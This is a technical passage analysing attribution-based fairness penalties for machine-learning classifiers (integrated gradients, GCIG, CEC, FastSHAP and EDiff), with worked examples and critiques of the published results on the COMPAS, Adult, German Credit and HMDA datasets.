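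Using more steps doesn't fix a related error in the training gradient. Let $f(x)=\max(0,x-c)$, again with $x=2$ and a baseline of 0. For $c$ between 0 and 2, the exact attribution is $2-c$, so its derivative with respect to $c$ is −1. But the sum only counts the points beyond $c$, and a tiny change in $c$ usually leaves that count unchanged, so the sum's derivative is zero whether $T$ is 8 or 8,000. In a ReLU network, gradient descent on the approximate attributions of the logit therefore misses the effect of moving the points where units switch on. A smooth activation avoids the problem if the steps are fine enough to sample its rounded corner.

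Each point takes about six units of work, including double backpropagation, compared with three for an ordinary training step, by the operation count in the previous section. Comparing two explanations takes $2T$ points per person, so the total is $1+4T$ times the ordinary work, or 33 times for $T=8$ and 129 times for $T=32$. Parallel hardware can avoid much of the added training time, since small networks leave most of a graphics processor idle. Unlike the number of coalitions, $T$ doesn't have to grow with the number of features.

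Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, measured how much an early fairness penalty based on integrated gradients slowed training. They trained a network to recognise toxic comments and penalised the squared attributions of identity words such as "gay". Training took 1 minute without the penalty, 6 minutes with 10 integration steps and 30 minutes with 50. They reduced the computation somewhat by treating the points along the path as constants when differentiating.

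The penalty reduced the average attribution of "gay" from 0.272 to 0.000. On artificial sentences that differed only in the identity word, a summed gap in false positive rates fell from 2.77 to 0.01. Liu and Avci also tried replacing every identity word with the same token, which corresponds to deleting the protected attribute. That removed the gap but lowered accuracy on real comments from 95.5 to 93.9 per cent, while the penalised network reached 95.8. In this experiment, at least, an attribution penalty worked better than hiding the attribute.

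A cheaper approximation draws random points instead of walking along the whole line. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) proposes expected gradients, which average over baselines drawn from the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}(x)=\mathbb E_{b,\alpha}\bigl[(x-b)\odot\nabla_x f_\theta\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Each training step can use just a few draws of $b$ and $\alpha$. Both people in a pair should share the same draws, because the sampling noise would otherwise look like unfairness in the penalty, as it does with SHAP.

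### GCIG: one person, two baselines

Popoola and Sheppard call their first penalty Group Counterfactual Integrated Gradients (GCIG). It explains the model's prediction for each person twice, using the average man and the average woman with the same true label as baselines, and penalises the difference between the two explanations. For a woman who repaid her loan, the baselines are the average features of the men who repaid and of the women who repaid.

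Write $b_{y,g}$ for the average of group $g$ among people with label $y$. The penalty divides each attribution vector by its length and measures the distance between the results:

$$V(x;y)=\left\|\frac{\mathrm{IG}(x;b_{y,0})}{\|\mathrm{IG}(x;b_{y,0})\|+\varepsilon}-\frac{\mathrm{IG}(x;b_{y,1})}{\|\mathrm{IG}(x;b_{y,1})\|+\varepsilon}\right\|_2 .$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The loss is $L_{\text{GCIG}}=\overline V_0+\overline V_1$, where $\overline V_y$ is the average of $V$ over the people in a batch with label $y$.

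FairX, the full training method, combines this penalty with cross-entropy and an outcome penalty in the loss $L_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_{\text{ig}}L_{\text{GCIG}}+\lambda_{\text{fair}}L_{\text{fair}}$. Popoola and Sheppard compute attributions for the logit to keep the sigmoid from flattening the gradients.

The baselines are moving averages. After each batch, the program mixes the batch's group average $\hat b_{y,g}$ into the old value:

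$$b_{y,g}\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,b_{y,g}+\gamma\,\hat b_{y,g}.$$

This reduces the noise from small groups. If each batch contains four women who repaid, the standard deviation of their average income is about half that of individual incomes. With $\gamma=0.1$, the moving average has a standard deviation of 0.11. But the features don't change during training, so a single pass over the data would give the exact averages.

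Popoola and Sheppard block gradients through the baselines. If training could change the two baselines, it could make them equal, and the penalty would be zero for any model. In GCIG as described, the baselines are averages of the raw inputs and don't depend on the model's parameters, so there is no gradient to block. The precaution would matter if the baselines were learned or computed from the network's internal representations.

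A more serious problem appears in a linear model, $f(x)=w^\top x+c$, which applies the same weights to everyone. Its integrated gradients are $w_j(x_j-b_j)$, so before rescaling, the difference between a person's two explanations is

$$w_j(x_j-b_{y,0,j})-w_j(x_j-b_{y,1,j})=w_j\,(b_{y,1,j}-b_{y,0,j}).$$

The person's own features cancel, leaving each feature's weight times the gap between its group averages. This product is nonzero for any feature that the model uses and whose average differs between the groups.

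Suppose the model scores everyone by $2\cdot\text{income}-\text{debt}$ and ignores sex. Among people who repay, men have an average income of 0.5 and women have an average income of 0, and both groups have an average debt of 0. An applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1 has attributions of (1, −1) against the men's average and (2, −1) against the women's. When each vector is divided by its ℓ2 length, the distance between them is 0.32. Although the model uses the same rule for everyone, this distance is higher than the average GCIG of any ordinary network in Popoola and Sheppard's main experiments.

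In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard give the squared version of this formula and defend it by arguing that features with different averages at the same label produce group-dependent reasoning "without legitimate predictive justification". But a feature can predict equally well in both groups and still have different averages at the same label. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with high incomes repay and 40 per cent of people with low incomes do, regardless of sex. If 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women have high incomes, then 75 per cent of the men who repay have high incomes, but only 46 per cent of the women who repay do. Income is a legitimate predictor here, but GCIG would still discourage the model from using it.

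By completeness, the differences add up to the gap in score between the average man and the average woman with the same label. For a linear model, this is also the gap between the groups' average logits. GCIG therefore resembles an outcome penalty applied feature by feature, similar to equalised odds, which requires equal true positive and false positive rates. GCIG does detect a fixed bonus for men if sex is an input, because the two baselines differ in sex.

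### CEC: two people, one baseline

Popoola and Sheppard's second method, Counterfactual Explanation Consistency (CEC), compares two people against one baseline. They introduce it with an example that counts against GCIG. One applicant earns $60,000 and comes from a group that averages $50,000, while the other earns $62,000 and comes from a group that averages $55,000. With separate baselines and equal weights, their attributions for income are in the ratio 10 to 7, although the second applicant earns more. With the first group's baseline for both, the ratio is 10 to 12, so the higher earner gets the larger attribution.

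The CEC argument is that the extra term from separate baselines is "spurious" because it reflects the groups' distributions and not discrimination. For a linear model, this term is the weight times the gap between the group averages, which is the entire unscaled difference that GCIG penalises. The CEC argument seems stronger than the one for GCIG if the aim is to find out whether the model applies different rules to different groups.

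CEC finds each person's counterpart by searching the training data for someone from the other group with the same true label and the most similar financial features. The financial features are those that reflect ability to repay, are legal to use and are not strong proxies for the protected attribute. The search can reject matches that are too distant. CEC runs the search and computes the baseline averages once, before training, so neither needs a gradient. Matching on the label has a weakness in lending, because only approved applicants have a repayment record.

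The loss is half the distance between the rescaled attribution vectors, squared and averaged over a batch of $m$ people:

$$L_{\text{CEC}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\tfrac12\left\|\frac{\mathrm{IG}(x_i;b_i)}{\|\mathrm{IG}(x_i;b_i)\|_2+\varepsilon}-\frac{\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x_i;b_i)}{\|\mathrm{IG}(\tilde x_i;b_i)\|_2+\varepsilon}\right\|_2\right)^2,$$

where $b_i$ is the average for person $i$'s own label and group. The CEC score used for evaluation leaves out the square. It runs from 0, when the vectors point in the same direction, to 1, when they point in opposite directions. The full training loss adds cross-entropy and a penalty on unequal error rates, with a weight of 1 on each fairness term.

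Popoola and Sheppard sort matched pairs into four regimes. In regime A, the partners get the same prediction for similar reasons. In regime B, they get the same prediction for different reasons, which Popoola and Sheppard call hidden bias. In regime C, the predictions differ but the reasons are similar, and in regime D both differ. The number of people in each regime depends on the threshold for counting two explanations as similar.

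They also offer a theorem that the shared baseline cancels out of the comparison. It does so only if the model has the same slope for both people. Write $g_k$ and $\tilde g_k$ for the two people's slopes on feature $k$, each constant along its path. The difference between their unscaled attributions is then

$$(x_k-\tilde x_k)\,g_k+(\tilde x_k-b_k)(g_k-\tilde g_k).$$

The first term comes from the difference between the two people. Unequal treatment appears only in the second term, which still contains the baseline. If a model counts debt twice as heavily against women but both people in a pair have the baseline debt, their attributions for debt are both zero and the comparison misses the unequal weight. Comparing many pairs with different debts will still reveal it.

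The average of a group can be a strange baseline. If each category has its own column, the average person may be 0.6 married and 0.4 single. The path from that baseline to a real applicant then passes through combinations that never occur in the data, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the training data don't constrain the gradients there. The choice of baseline can also have a large effect. In a test on 500 images, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a quality score for integrated gradients of 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with an average-colour image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input. Tabular data may behave differently.

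### What normalisation changes

Dividing each attribution vector by its length (normalisation) prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking all the model's scores or making them more extreme. For example, multiplying all the weights of a linear model by 20 leaves its CEC score unchanged. With probability gradients, training can lower the penalty by making scores more extreme.

But normalising the attributions also removes the guarantee that applicants with identical explanations get identical scores. Suppose the baseline has a logit of −1, one applicant has attributions of (0.4, 0.4), and the other has (2, 2). Their logits are −0.2 and 3, so the model rejects the first and approves the second. Their normalised explanations are identical, which puts the pair in regime C with a CEC score of zero.

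Training can also lower both penalties by making the model rely on fewer features. If a linear model uses only income, every normalised vector is +1 or −1, depending on whether the person's income is above or below the baseline. Partners with similar incomes nearly always get the same value, so the CEC score is close to zero. Counting how many features account for most of the attribution before and after training could rule this out.

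Small attribution vectors are also a problem because the derivative of a normalised vector is proportional to one over its original length. An explanation of length 0.01 can therefore produce a gradient 100 times as large as an explanation of length 1. Suppose two partners have attributions of (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). Their scores are equal and both are almost at the baseline, but their CEC score is 0.71. A baseline equal to the group average makes such cases more likely, since typical people are closest to it. With many features, few people are near the average on all of them, but attributions also shrink if the model's predictions become nearly constant.

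CEC sets $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-8}$, which prevents division by zero but is too small to limit gradients at realistic vector lengths. A much larger $\varepsilon$ would limit them. Dividing every vector in a batch by the batch's average length, and differentiating through that average, would also limit the gradients of short vectors while keeping the penalty independent of the model's overall scale.

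The type of length also matters when comparing penalty values. Popoola and Sheppard's description of GCIG uses the ℓ2 length, but their algorithm divides by the ℓ1 length, the sum of absolute values. In the income and debt example, switching from ℓ2 to ℓ1 lowers the penalty from 0.32 to 0.24, and the gap can be larger with more features.

### GCIG results

Popoola and Sheppard compared FairX with an ordinary network and five methods that target outcomes, using four datasets and five-fold cross-validation. They typically used 8 or 16 steps and reported a slowdown of about $T$ times. The table compares the ordinary network with FairX. The equalised odds (EO) gap is the sum of the differences between groups in true and false positive rates.

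| Dataset | GCIG | F1 | EO gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.830 → 0.833 | 0.333 → 0.120 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.967 → 0.967 | 0.023 → 0.023 |
| Adult | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.669 → 0.676 | 0.142 → 0.141 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.538 → 0.534 | 0.076 → 0.062 |

GCIG fell by 65 to 82 per cent with almost no loss of F1. The models were also trained with an outcome penalty, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the attribution term.

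An ablation on COMPAS, which adds the terms one at a time, isolates the effect of the attribution term and finds it small. GCIG was 0.030 without any fairness term, 0.028 with the attribution term alone (a 6 per cent improvement, according to the paper) and 0.023 with both terms. The starting value is hard to reconcile with the main results, where the ordinary network had a GCIG of 0.193. Even with no fairness term, the network in the ablation had a lower GCIG than FairX had in the main table.

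The F1 of 0.967 on COMPAS is also suspiciously high. In *Lab*, an online exercise on the same data, a logistic regression using age and prior offences has an accuracy of 68 per cent on the test set and an F1 of 0.66 on the training set. In *Fairness Week 2*, Bergeron and Hardebolle (2025) find that the commercial COMPAS tool is right for 65.9 per cent of 6,172 defendants, the same number of records that Popoola and Sheppard used.

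One possible explanation is that the inputs included the COMPAS file's is_recid column, which marks 3,471 of 7,214 people as having reoffended at any time in the records. *Predicting Crime* reports that 3,251 people were charged again within two years, which is the usual label. If the larger group includes everyone in the smaller one, a model that copied is_recid would have a precision of 0.937, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.967. This may be a coincidence, particularly as Popoola and Sheppard used a smaller version of the file. But copying is_recid would also explain why five of their seven methods had the same F1 and EO gap.

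### CEC results

For CEC, Popoola and Sheppard used 32 steps and networks with two hidden layers. They say that with the steps computed in parallel, training takes about 3 to 5 times as long as usual. Besides German Credit and Adult, they used a synthetic dataset and 2024 US mortgage records (HMDA), again with five-fold cross-validation. In each cell, the ordinary network comes first.

| Dataset | CEC score | AUC | EO gap | Regime B (%) |
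|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.559 → 0.208 | 0.735 → 0.693 | 0.210 → 0.018 | 67.9 → 17.1 |
| Adult | 0.478 → 0.083 | 0.907 → 0.876 | 0.124 → 0.062 | 67.8 → 1.0 |
| Synthetic | 0.293 → 0.275 | 0.992 → 0.996 | 0.049 → 0.019 | 38.9 → 30.0 |
| HMDA | 0.360 → 0.159 | 0.998 → 0.995 | 0.006 → 0.008 | 50.7 → 1.0 |

Here the EO gap is the larger of the two differences in error rates, not their sum, so it isn't comparable with the GCIG table. The HMDA row needs caution. The paper's prose gives the final CEC score as 0.26, and the table reports a standard deviation of 0.078 for the final AUC. Because AUC can't exceed 1, a mean of 0.995 across five folds allows a standard deviation of at most about 0.01.

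The synthetic data are the most informative about the CEC score. Their labels depend only on ten financial features that are independent of the protected attribute, so a model that learns the true rule treats both groups alike. The ordinary network predicted these labels almost perfectly but still had a CEC score of 0.293. Imperfect matches can explain nearly all of that score. With ten independent, normally distributed features and about 2,000 candidates, the nearest match is typically 1.7 standard deviations away, while a typical person is 3.2 from the average. For a linear model with equal weights, this alone gives a CEC score of about 0.28. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge that a fair model can score above zero for this reason, but they also count 39 per cent of people in this experiment as subject to hidden bias.

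Popoola and Sheppard don't match on education or marital status in Adult because both are possible proxies for sex, so partners can differ in either. A network that uses education will give partners with different education different explanations, even if it treats men's and women's education alike. Training on CEC discourages the network from using education at all, which may account for some of the lost AUC. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether education is a fair basis for predicting income.

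On German Credit, an ablation shows a much larger effect than the one for GCIG. The CEC term alone lowered the score from 0.578 to 0.233 and the EO gap from 0.262 to exactly zero, with an F1 of 0.8235. The network may have approved everyone, which is a simpler explanation than Popoola and Sheppard's suggestion that consistent reasoning naturally leads to equal outcomes. The dataset contains 700 good credit risks and 300 bad ones, so approving everyone gives a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of $2\times0.7/1.7=0.8235$, with no gap in error rates. They did observe near-constant predictions on this dataset, but only at higher weights on the CEC term.

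## Can an explainer be trained alongside the model?

Input gradients and integrated gradients are alternatives to SHAP that need only a few backward passes. Germino and colleagues keep SHAP but train a second network, in the same loop as the model, to approximate Shapley values quickly. It is less clear how a penalty on the second network's output can change the model.

### How FastSHAP learns Shapley values

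KernelSHAP solves a separate regression for every person. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train one explainer network to solve it for everyone. The explainer has its own weights $\eta$, takes a person's features and returns one number $\phi_{\eta,i}(x)$ per feature. Each training step draws some people and some random coalitions, with KernelSHAP's preference for small and large ones, and adjusts $\eta$ to lower

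$$L_{\text{FS}}=\mathbb E_{x,S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_{\eta,i}(x)\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The attributions of the known features should add up to the change in score from revealing them. Training on this loss doesn't require computing true Shapley values.

As in KernelSHAP, the attributions of all $d$ features must also add up to the full change in score. Without that constraint, the best answer for $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ would be $(0,0)$. Jethani and colleagues enforce it by dividing any shortfall equally among the features:

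$$\phi^{\text{corr}}_i(x)=\phi_{\eta,i}(x)+\frac1d\Bigl(v(N)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j}\phi_{\eta,j}(x)\Bigr).$$

This turns $(0,0)$ into the correct $(½,½)$. They prove that the correction never moves an estimate further from the true values, and that a flexible enough explainer, with enough data and perfect optimisation, would output exact Shapley values. On census data with 12 features, the average error was 0.023 when they applied the correction throughout, 0.041 when they applied it only after training, and 0.050 without it.

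On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations per person to match a single pass through the explainer. Training the explainer took 694 minutes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Explaining 1,000 images then took about two seconds, compared with 454 minutes for KernelSHAP, so training an explainer saves time overall after about 1,500 images. This assumes the model stays the same, but a fairness penalty needs explanations of a model that changes at every training step.

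### EDiff and its training loop

Germino and colleagues' measure, Explanation Difference (EDiff), is the average $\ell_1$ distance $D$ from the first section, with each person compared with a copy whose protected attribute is flipped. The distance includes the attribution of the protected attribute itself, so with exact Shapley values and a shared baseline, EDiff is at least as large as the average change in score when the attribute flips. The argument is the same as for integrated gradients. EDiff detects a fixed bonus for men, and poor matches can't inflate it, because the two versions of a person differ only in the protected attribute.

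The easiest way to get a perfect EDiff is to remove the protected attribute from the inputs, because the two versions of each person then become identical. Germino and colleagues don't test a plain network without that attribute, and neither do Wang and colleagues.

A model that receives the attribute but ignores it is a harder case, because its EDiff depends on how the explainer fills in unknown features. By default, Jethani and colleagues use another network, which learns to predict the model's output from partial inputs. Knowing someone's sex then changes their expected income, so sex receives an attribution even if the model never uses it. Suppose the score is simply income, and men average 0.5 and women 0, with equal numbers of each. At an income of 1, the attributions for income and sex are 0.625 and 0.125 for a man, and 0.875 and −0.125 for a woman. EDiff is 0.5, even though the model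 gives both the same score. Germino and colleagues' algorithm evaluates the model directly, without the extra network, so an accurate explainer would give this model an EDiff of 0.

The training loss has three parts with equal weights:

$$L=L_{\text{F1}}+L_{\text{SP}}+L_{\text{EDiff}}.$$

$L_{\text{F1}}$ is one minus a smoothed F1 score, which AnyLoss makes differentiable, and $L_{\text{SP}}$ is the demographic parity gap (statistical parity in the paper). Each epoch then goes as follows:

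1. Draw a random coalition, hide the remaining features, and compute the FastSHAP loss for the current model.
2. Update the explainer with that loss.
3. Score everyone with the model and compute $L_{\text{F1}}$ and $L_{\text{SP}}$.
4. Run the explainer on both versions of each person and compute $L_{\text{EDiff}}$.
5. Add up the three terms and update the model.

This loop trains the explainer only on real records, but step 4 also applies it to copies with the protected attribute flipped. In Adult, flipping sex produces records of women listed as husbands, and nothing in the FastSHAP loss makes the explainer accurate for them. Adding the flipped copies to step 1 would fix this.

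To save time, Germino and colleagues compute the explainer's loss and EDiff on a random part of the data, which grows from 5 to 10, 20 and 50 per cent in successive quarters of training, an average of 21 per cent. They reason that small samples are enough to reveal the large patterns a model learns early, while later differences are subtler. Five per cent is about 1,700 people in the Adult training set, but six or seven in the training set for their Diabetes data. Jethani and colleagues found that FastSHAP remained competitive on an image dataset with a tenth of the training images, though the model it explained wasn't changing.

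### Training times

The table shows the average times for Adult.

| Training loss | Time per model | Total for the search over settings |
|---|---|---|
| F1 only | 0.09 s | 45.86 s |
| All three terms | 5.51 s | 892.47 s |
| All three terms, growing subsamples | 0.90 s | 145.46 s |

Based on the times per model, training with the full loss is 61 times slower than training the F1 network, and the growing subsamples reduce that to 10 times. The total times give ratios of 19 and 3. The per-model times seem to use different divisors. Dividing the totals for the full loss and the subsamples by 162, the number of combinations of settings, gives the published times, but the F1 total has to be divided by about three times as much, perhaps because each of the three cross-validation folds was counted separately. Dividing the F1 total by 162 as well gives 0.28 seconds per network, so the lower ratios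 are probably right.

Training on EDiff alone also took oddly little time. It took 43.38 seconds in total, less than training on F1 alone, although it should need the same explainer as the full loss. It has fewer settings to search because it doesn't use AnyLoss, but even with 54 combinations instead of 162, it would take only 0.8 seconds per combination. The explainer therefore doesn't obviously account for the 5.51 seconds.

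The earlier extrapolation for KernelSHAP gave ten days per model on Adult, whereas searching all 162 combinations with FastSHAP took 15 minutes, although hardware and training lengths differ. The growing subsamples saved 84 per cent of the total time on Adult, 66 per cent on average over the nine datasets, and 22 per cent on Diabetes, where there was little time to save.

### Results on nine datasets

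Germino and colleagues ran ten trials, each with a new split into training and test data, and ranked nine methods on each measure. To measure EDiff, they fitted a new FastSHAP explainer to each finished model. Without this step, a model could score well just because the explainer trained with it was inaccurate. The table gives average ranks for seven of the methods, where 1 is the best.

| Method | F1 | Demographic parity | EDiff |
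|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on F1 | 2.06 | 6.59 | 6.05 |
| Editing the data before training | 2.29 | 6.50 | 5.12 |
| Training under outcome constraints | 5.09 | 3.91 | 6.96 |
| Adjusting decisions after training | 7.75 | 3.67 | 5.10 |
| Network trained on EDiff | 7.86 | 3.67 | 2.49 |
| All three terms | 4.15 | 3.92 | 3.21 |
| All three terms, growing subsamples | 4.11 | 3.91 | 3.15 |

The three-part loss does fairly well on everything, and the growing subsamples don't seem to hurt it. Constraining only the outcomes left the explanations less equal than ordinary training did, at least by rank. But ranks don't show the size of a difference, so a gap of two places may matter much more on one dataset than on another.

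Germino and colleagues compared six methods for people with different priorities. They sampled weights for F1, demographic parity and EDiff uniformly from all non-negative combinations that add up to one, and checked which method had the best weighted average for each combination. The three-part loss with growing subsamples had the best average for 59 per cent of weightings, followed by editing the data with 17 per cent.

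That share depends heavily on the scale of EDiff. Suppose method A scores 0.90 on F1, 0.90 on parity and 0.95 on EDiff (where higher is now better), while method B scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. A wins whenever the weight on EDiff is more than a seventh of the weight on F1, which is true of 88 per cent of weightings. If EDiff is rescaled so that A leads on it by 0.05 instead of 0.35, A wins under only half of them. The five rivals also aren't designed to reduce EDiff, so a method that is has an advantage wherever EDiff gets much weight. The 59 per cent is good evidence that the method is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't mean that the method would be the best choice for 59 per cent of users.

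### How the gradient reaches the model

The model's parameters $\theta$ don't appear in the EDiff penalty as the paper prints it. Step 4 feeds a person's features to the explainer, and the explainer calculates its output from those features and its own weights $\eta$. Those weights depend on earlier versions of the model, because the explainer learned from them, but ordinary training software doesn't differentiate through past updates. So

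$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{EDiff}}}{\partial\theta}=0,$$

and the third term has no effect on step 5.

A learned explainer can depend only loosely on the model it explains. *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) describes a test on a different kind of model, which replaces a trained anomaly detector's weights with random ones and leaves the explainer's weights unchanged. The explainer still produced a structured ranking, with a correlation of 0.27 to the original.

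The correction from FastSHAP would restore a gradient, because it contains $v(N)$, the model's own score for the person. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the change in this score when the protected attribute flips, and let $u_i$ be the change in feature $i$'s corrected attribution just after the explainer's last update, when the change in score was $\Delta_{\text{old}}$. If the model then moves while the explainer stays still, the correction spreads the difference equally over the features, and the penalty for this person is

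$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\Bigl|\,u_i+\frac{\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{old}}}{d}\Bigr| .$$

The baseline score cancels, so the model affects the penalty only through $\Delta_\theta$. The gradient is

$$\frac{n_+-n_-}{d}\cdot\frac{\partial\Delta_\theta}{\partial\theta},$$

where $n_+$ is the number of features whose corrected attribution rises when the attribute flips, and $n_-$ is the number whose attribution falls.

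If the explainer's uncorrected output doesn't react to the flip, every $u_i$ equals $\Delta_{\text{old}}/d$ and the penalty is $|\Delta_\theta|$. Training then makes the model give both versions of a person the same score. This is a reasonable fairness penalty, but computing it needs only two model evaluations and no explainer.

A more accurate explainer can make the gradient worse. For example, a linear model of income, debt and sex might give men a bonus of 1.5. The correct changes in attribution are then 0, 0 and 1.5, so EDiff is 1.5. If training cuts the bonus to 1.2 before the explainer's next update, the true EDiff falls to 1.2. But the correction subtracts 0.1 from each of the explainer's changes, giving −0.1, −0.1 and 1.4, and the penalty rises to 1.6. Because two changes are now negative and only one is positive, gradient descent pushes the bonus back up until the explainer catches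 up with the model. Even at the start, when only sex has a nonzero change, the gradient is a third of what a penalty on $|\Delta_\theta|$ would give, and with Adult's 94 columns it would be one ninety-fourth.

The correction also provides no gradient for a person when changing their protected attribute changes the reasons for their score but not the score itself. In the loan example from the first section, an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 1 gets the same score whether they are a man or a woman, whatever the value of $g$. The true EDiff has a derivative of 2 with respect to $g$, but $\Delta_\theta$ is always zero, so its derivative is zero too. Germino and colleagues use this kind of applicant to motivate the measure. Applicants whose income and debt differ would still provide some gradient.

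The paper doesn't say whether its explainer applies the correction during training. Germino and colleagues have released their code, so a reader could find out by checking whether the explainer's output includes the current model's score and whether that score still carries a gradient. Another easy test is to run a single training step on the EDiff term alone and see whether the model's weights change.

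A gradient could also reach the model if the two networks shared layers, as they do in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025), where one network outputs both the prediction and its Shapley values. If the EDiff loss updated a separate explainer, the explainer could lower the penalty by outputting equal attributions for an unfair model. The printed algorithm avoids this by training the explainer only on the FastSHAP loss. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates a related danger of joint training. When a network that selects important features is trained together with one that predicts from them, the selection can encode the prediction.

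### What the ablation suggests

Germino and colleagues also trained networks on every combination of the three terms. These are average ranks out of eight.

| Training loss | F1 | Demographic parity | EDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.07 | 6.67 | 7.28 |
| SP | 6.11 | 2.64 | 2.23 |
| EDiff | 6.80 | 4.22 | 3.82 |
| F1 + SP | 2.53 | 5.33 | 6.11 |
| F1 + EDiff | 3.50 | 5.65 | 5.32 |
| SP + EDiff | 6.67 | 2.90 | 2.08 |
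| All three | 4.17 | 4.30 | 4.62 |
| All three, growing subsamples | 4.15 | 4.29 | 4.54 |

Training on demographic parity alone gave a better EDiff rank than training on EDiff alone (2.23 versus 3.82). The standard errors are only 0.15, so this is unlikely to be chance. Part of the explanation is that a network trained only for parity can give everyone nearly the same score, which makes all attributions small. Germino and colleagues note that the parity-only network has no predictive utility. A network trained only on EDiff could do the same, but apparently did so less well. This suggests that the EDiff term provides a weak or misdirected gradient. The result is even consistent with no gradient at all, since an untrained network also predicts badly and often has small attributions.

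The F1 rows are evidence against a complete break in the gradient. Adding EDiff to the F1 loss improved the EDiff rank from 7.28 to 5.32 and worsened the F1 rank from 2.07 to 3.50. If the term had no influence, the two networks would differ only by chance. The parity rank also improved, from 6.67 to 5.65. We would expect this if the penalty mainly reduced how much the score changes when the attribute flips, but a true attribution penalty could have the same effect.

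Hyperparameter selection could produce such a result without a gradient. Cross-validation sets each method's network size, learning rate and number of epochs. If that selection takes EDiff into account, it can favour smaller or less thoroughly trained networks, which tend to have lower EDiff and lower F1. Repeating the comparison with identical settings for both losses would separate the two explanations. Without that check, I read the ablation as stronger evidence for the method as a whole than for the gradient of its third term.

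### An explainer that lags behind the model

Each model update makes the explainer slightly out of date. Suppose a model weight moves by 0.02 per step, and each explainer update closes a tenth of the gap between the explainer's estimate of that weight and its current value. The gap then settles at 0.18, or nine steps' worth of change. With ten explainer updates per model update, it settles at 0.011.

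Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this lag by training a FastSHAP-style explainer alongside an agent learning a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The game had only eight features and 53 states, so they could compare the explainer's output with exact Shapley values throughout training. The error spiked when the agent's play improved sharply if the explainer was updated only once or twice per agent update, but it stayed relatively low with 10 or 50 updates. Germino and colleagues' algorithm makes one explainer update per model update, a ratio that did badly here, although a small network learning from a fixed dataset may change less abruptly than a game-playing agent.

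In Germino and colleagues' experiments, the FastSHAP loss levelled off within 100 epochs on all nine datasets but ended below its starting point on only five. This may not mean the explainer failed on the other four. An untrained model gives everyone similar scores, so an untrained explainer that outputs numbers near zero is almost correct, and its loss starts low. Beechey and Şimşek saw the same low error at the start. The loss can also rise while the explainer stays perfect. In a model that has learned $x_1x_2$, the correct attributions of ½ and ½ miss each one-feature coalition's score by ½, so the loss cannot fall below 0.25. Checking whether the explainer stays accurate as the model changes would require periodically comparing its attributions with well-estimated Shapley values for a few people.

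EDiff on the finished models improved even where the FastSHAP loss had not. This is less surprising if the explainer applied the correction, because an explainer that ignores the flip turns the penalty into $|\Delta_\theta|$, which is a usable training signal.

The noise in the explainer's training is easier to reduce. Jethani and colleagues found that single coalitions give very noisy gradients, and for tabular data they used 32 to 64 per person, each paired with its complement. Beechey and Şimşek drew one random completion for each coalition instead of using a separate network to fill in unknown features. In their test, this method halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact coalition values.

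A learned explainer could also supply only part of the gradient. The derivative of the $\ell_1$ distance depends on the sign of each feature's difference and the derivative of each Shapley value. The explainer can provide the signs, which can be right even if its estimates are slightly off, while a few randomly sampled coalitions, scored by the current model, provide the derivatives. If the signs are right, the resulting gradient is correct on average for EDiff itself, including for applicants whose score doesn't change when the attribute flips. An explainer that lags behind the model would then bias the gradient only where it gets a sign wrong, which is most likely when the difference is already close to zero.

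## When do Shapley values have a closed form?

For some models, a formula gives exact Shapley values and also supplies their gradient. Linear models are the simplest case. In $f(x)=w^\top x+c$, revealing feature $i$ changes the score by the same amount whichever features are already known, so averaging over orders changes nothing:

$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar x_i),$$

where $\bar x_i$ is the feature's average over the baseline rows. On Adult this takes 14 multiplications per person, and the derivative with respect to $w_i$ is simply $x_i-\bar x_i$. The formula assumes that the explainer fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones.

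With this formula, the average distance between matched partners becomes

$$D=\sum_i |w_i|\cdot\overline{|x_i-\tilde x_i|}.$$

This is a weighted version of the lasso, a standard penalty on the absolute size of a model's weights. If partners differ by 0.5 on average in education and by 0.1 in income, the weight on education is penalized five times as heavily as the weight on income. The quality of the matches therefore determines how heavily each feature is penalized. If the counterpart is the same person with the protected attribute flipped, only the attribute's own weight remains, and $D=|w_a|$.

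Additive models are almost as easy. They replace each $w_ix_i$ with a curve $f_i(x_i)$, and the Shapley value is $f_i(x_i)$ minus the average of $f_i$ over the baseline rows. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that SHAP attributions recover such a model when its features don't interact. An additive model can't count debt more heavily against women than against men, since that would be an interaction between debt and sex. It can treat women and men differently only by adding a fixed amount for sex or by relying on features that correlate with sex. Restricting a model to be additive therefore prevents some of the unfairness that a fairness penalty is meant to reduce.

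### The auditor's regression

Hickey and colleagues use the linear formula to train boosted trees, which are nonlinear. This works because they explain only the simple model that an outside auditor might fit to the trees' scores. They call the original model explicably fair with respect to that auditor if the protected attribute has the same average attribution for both groups in the auditor's model.

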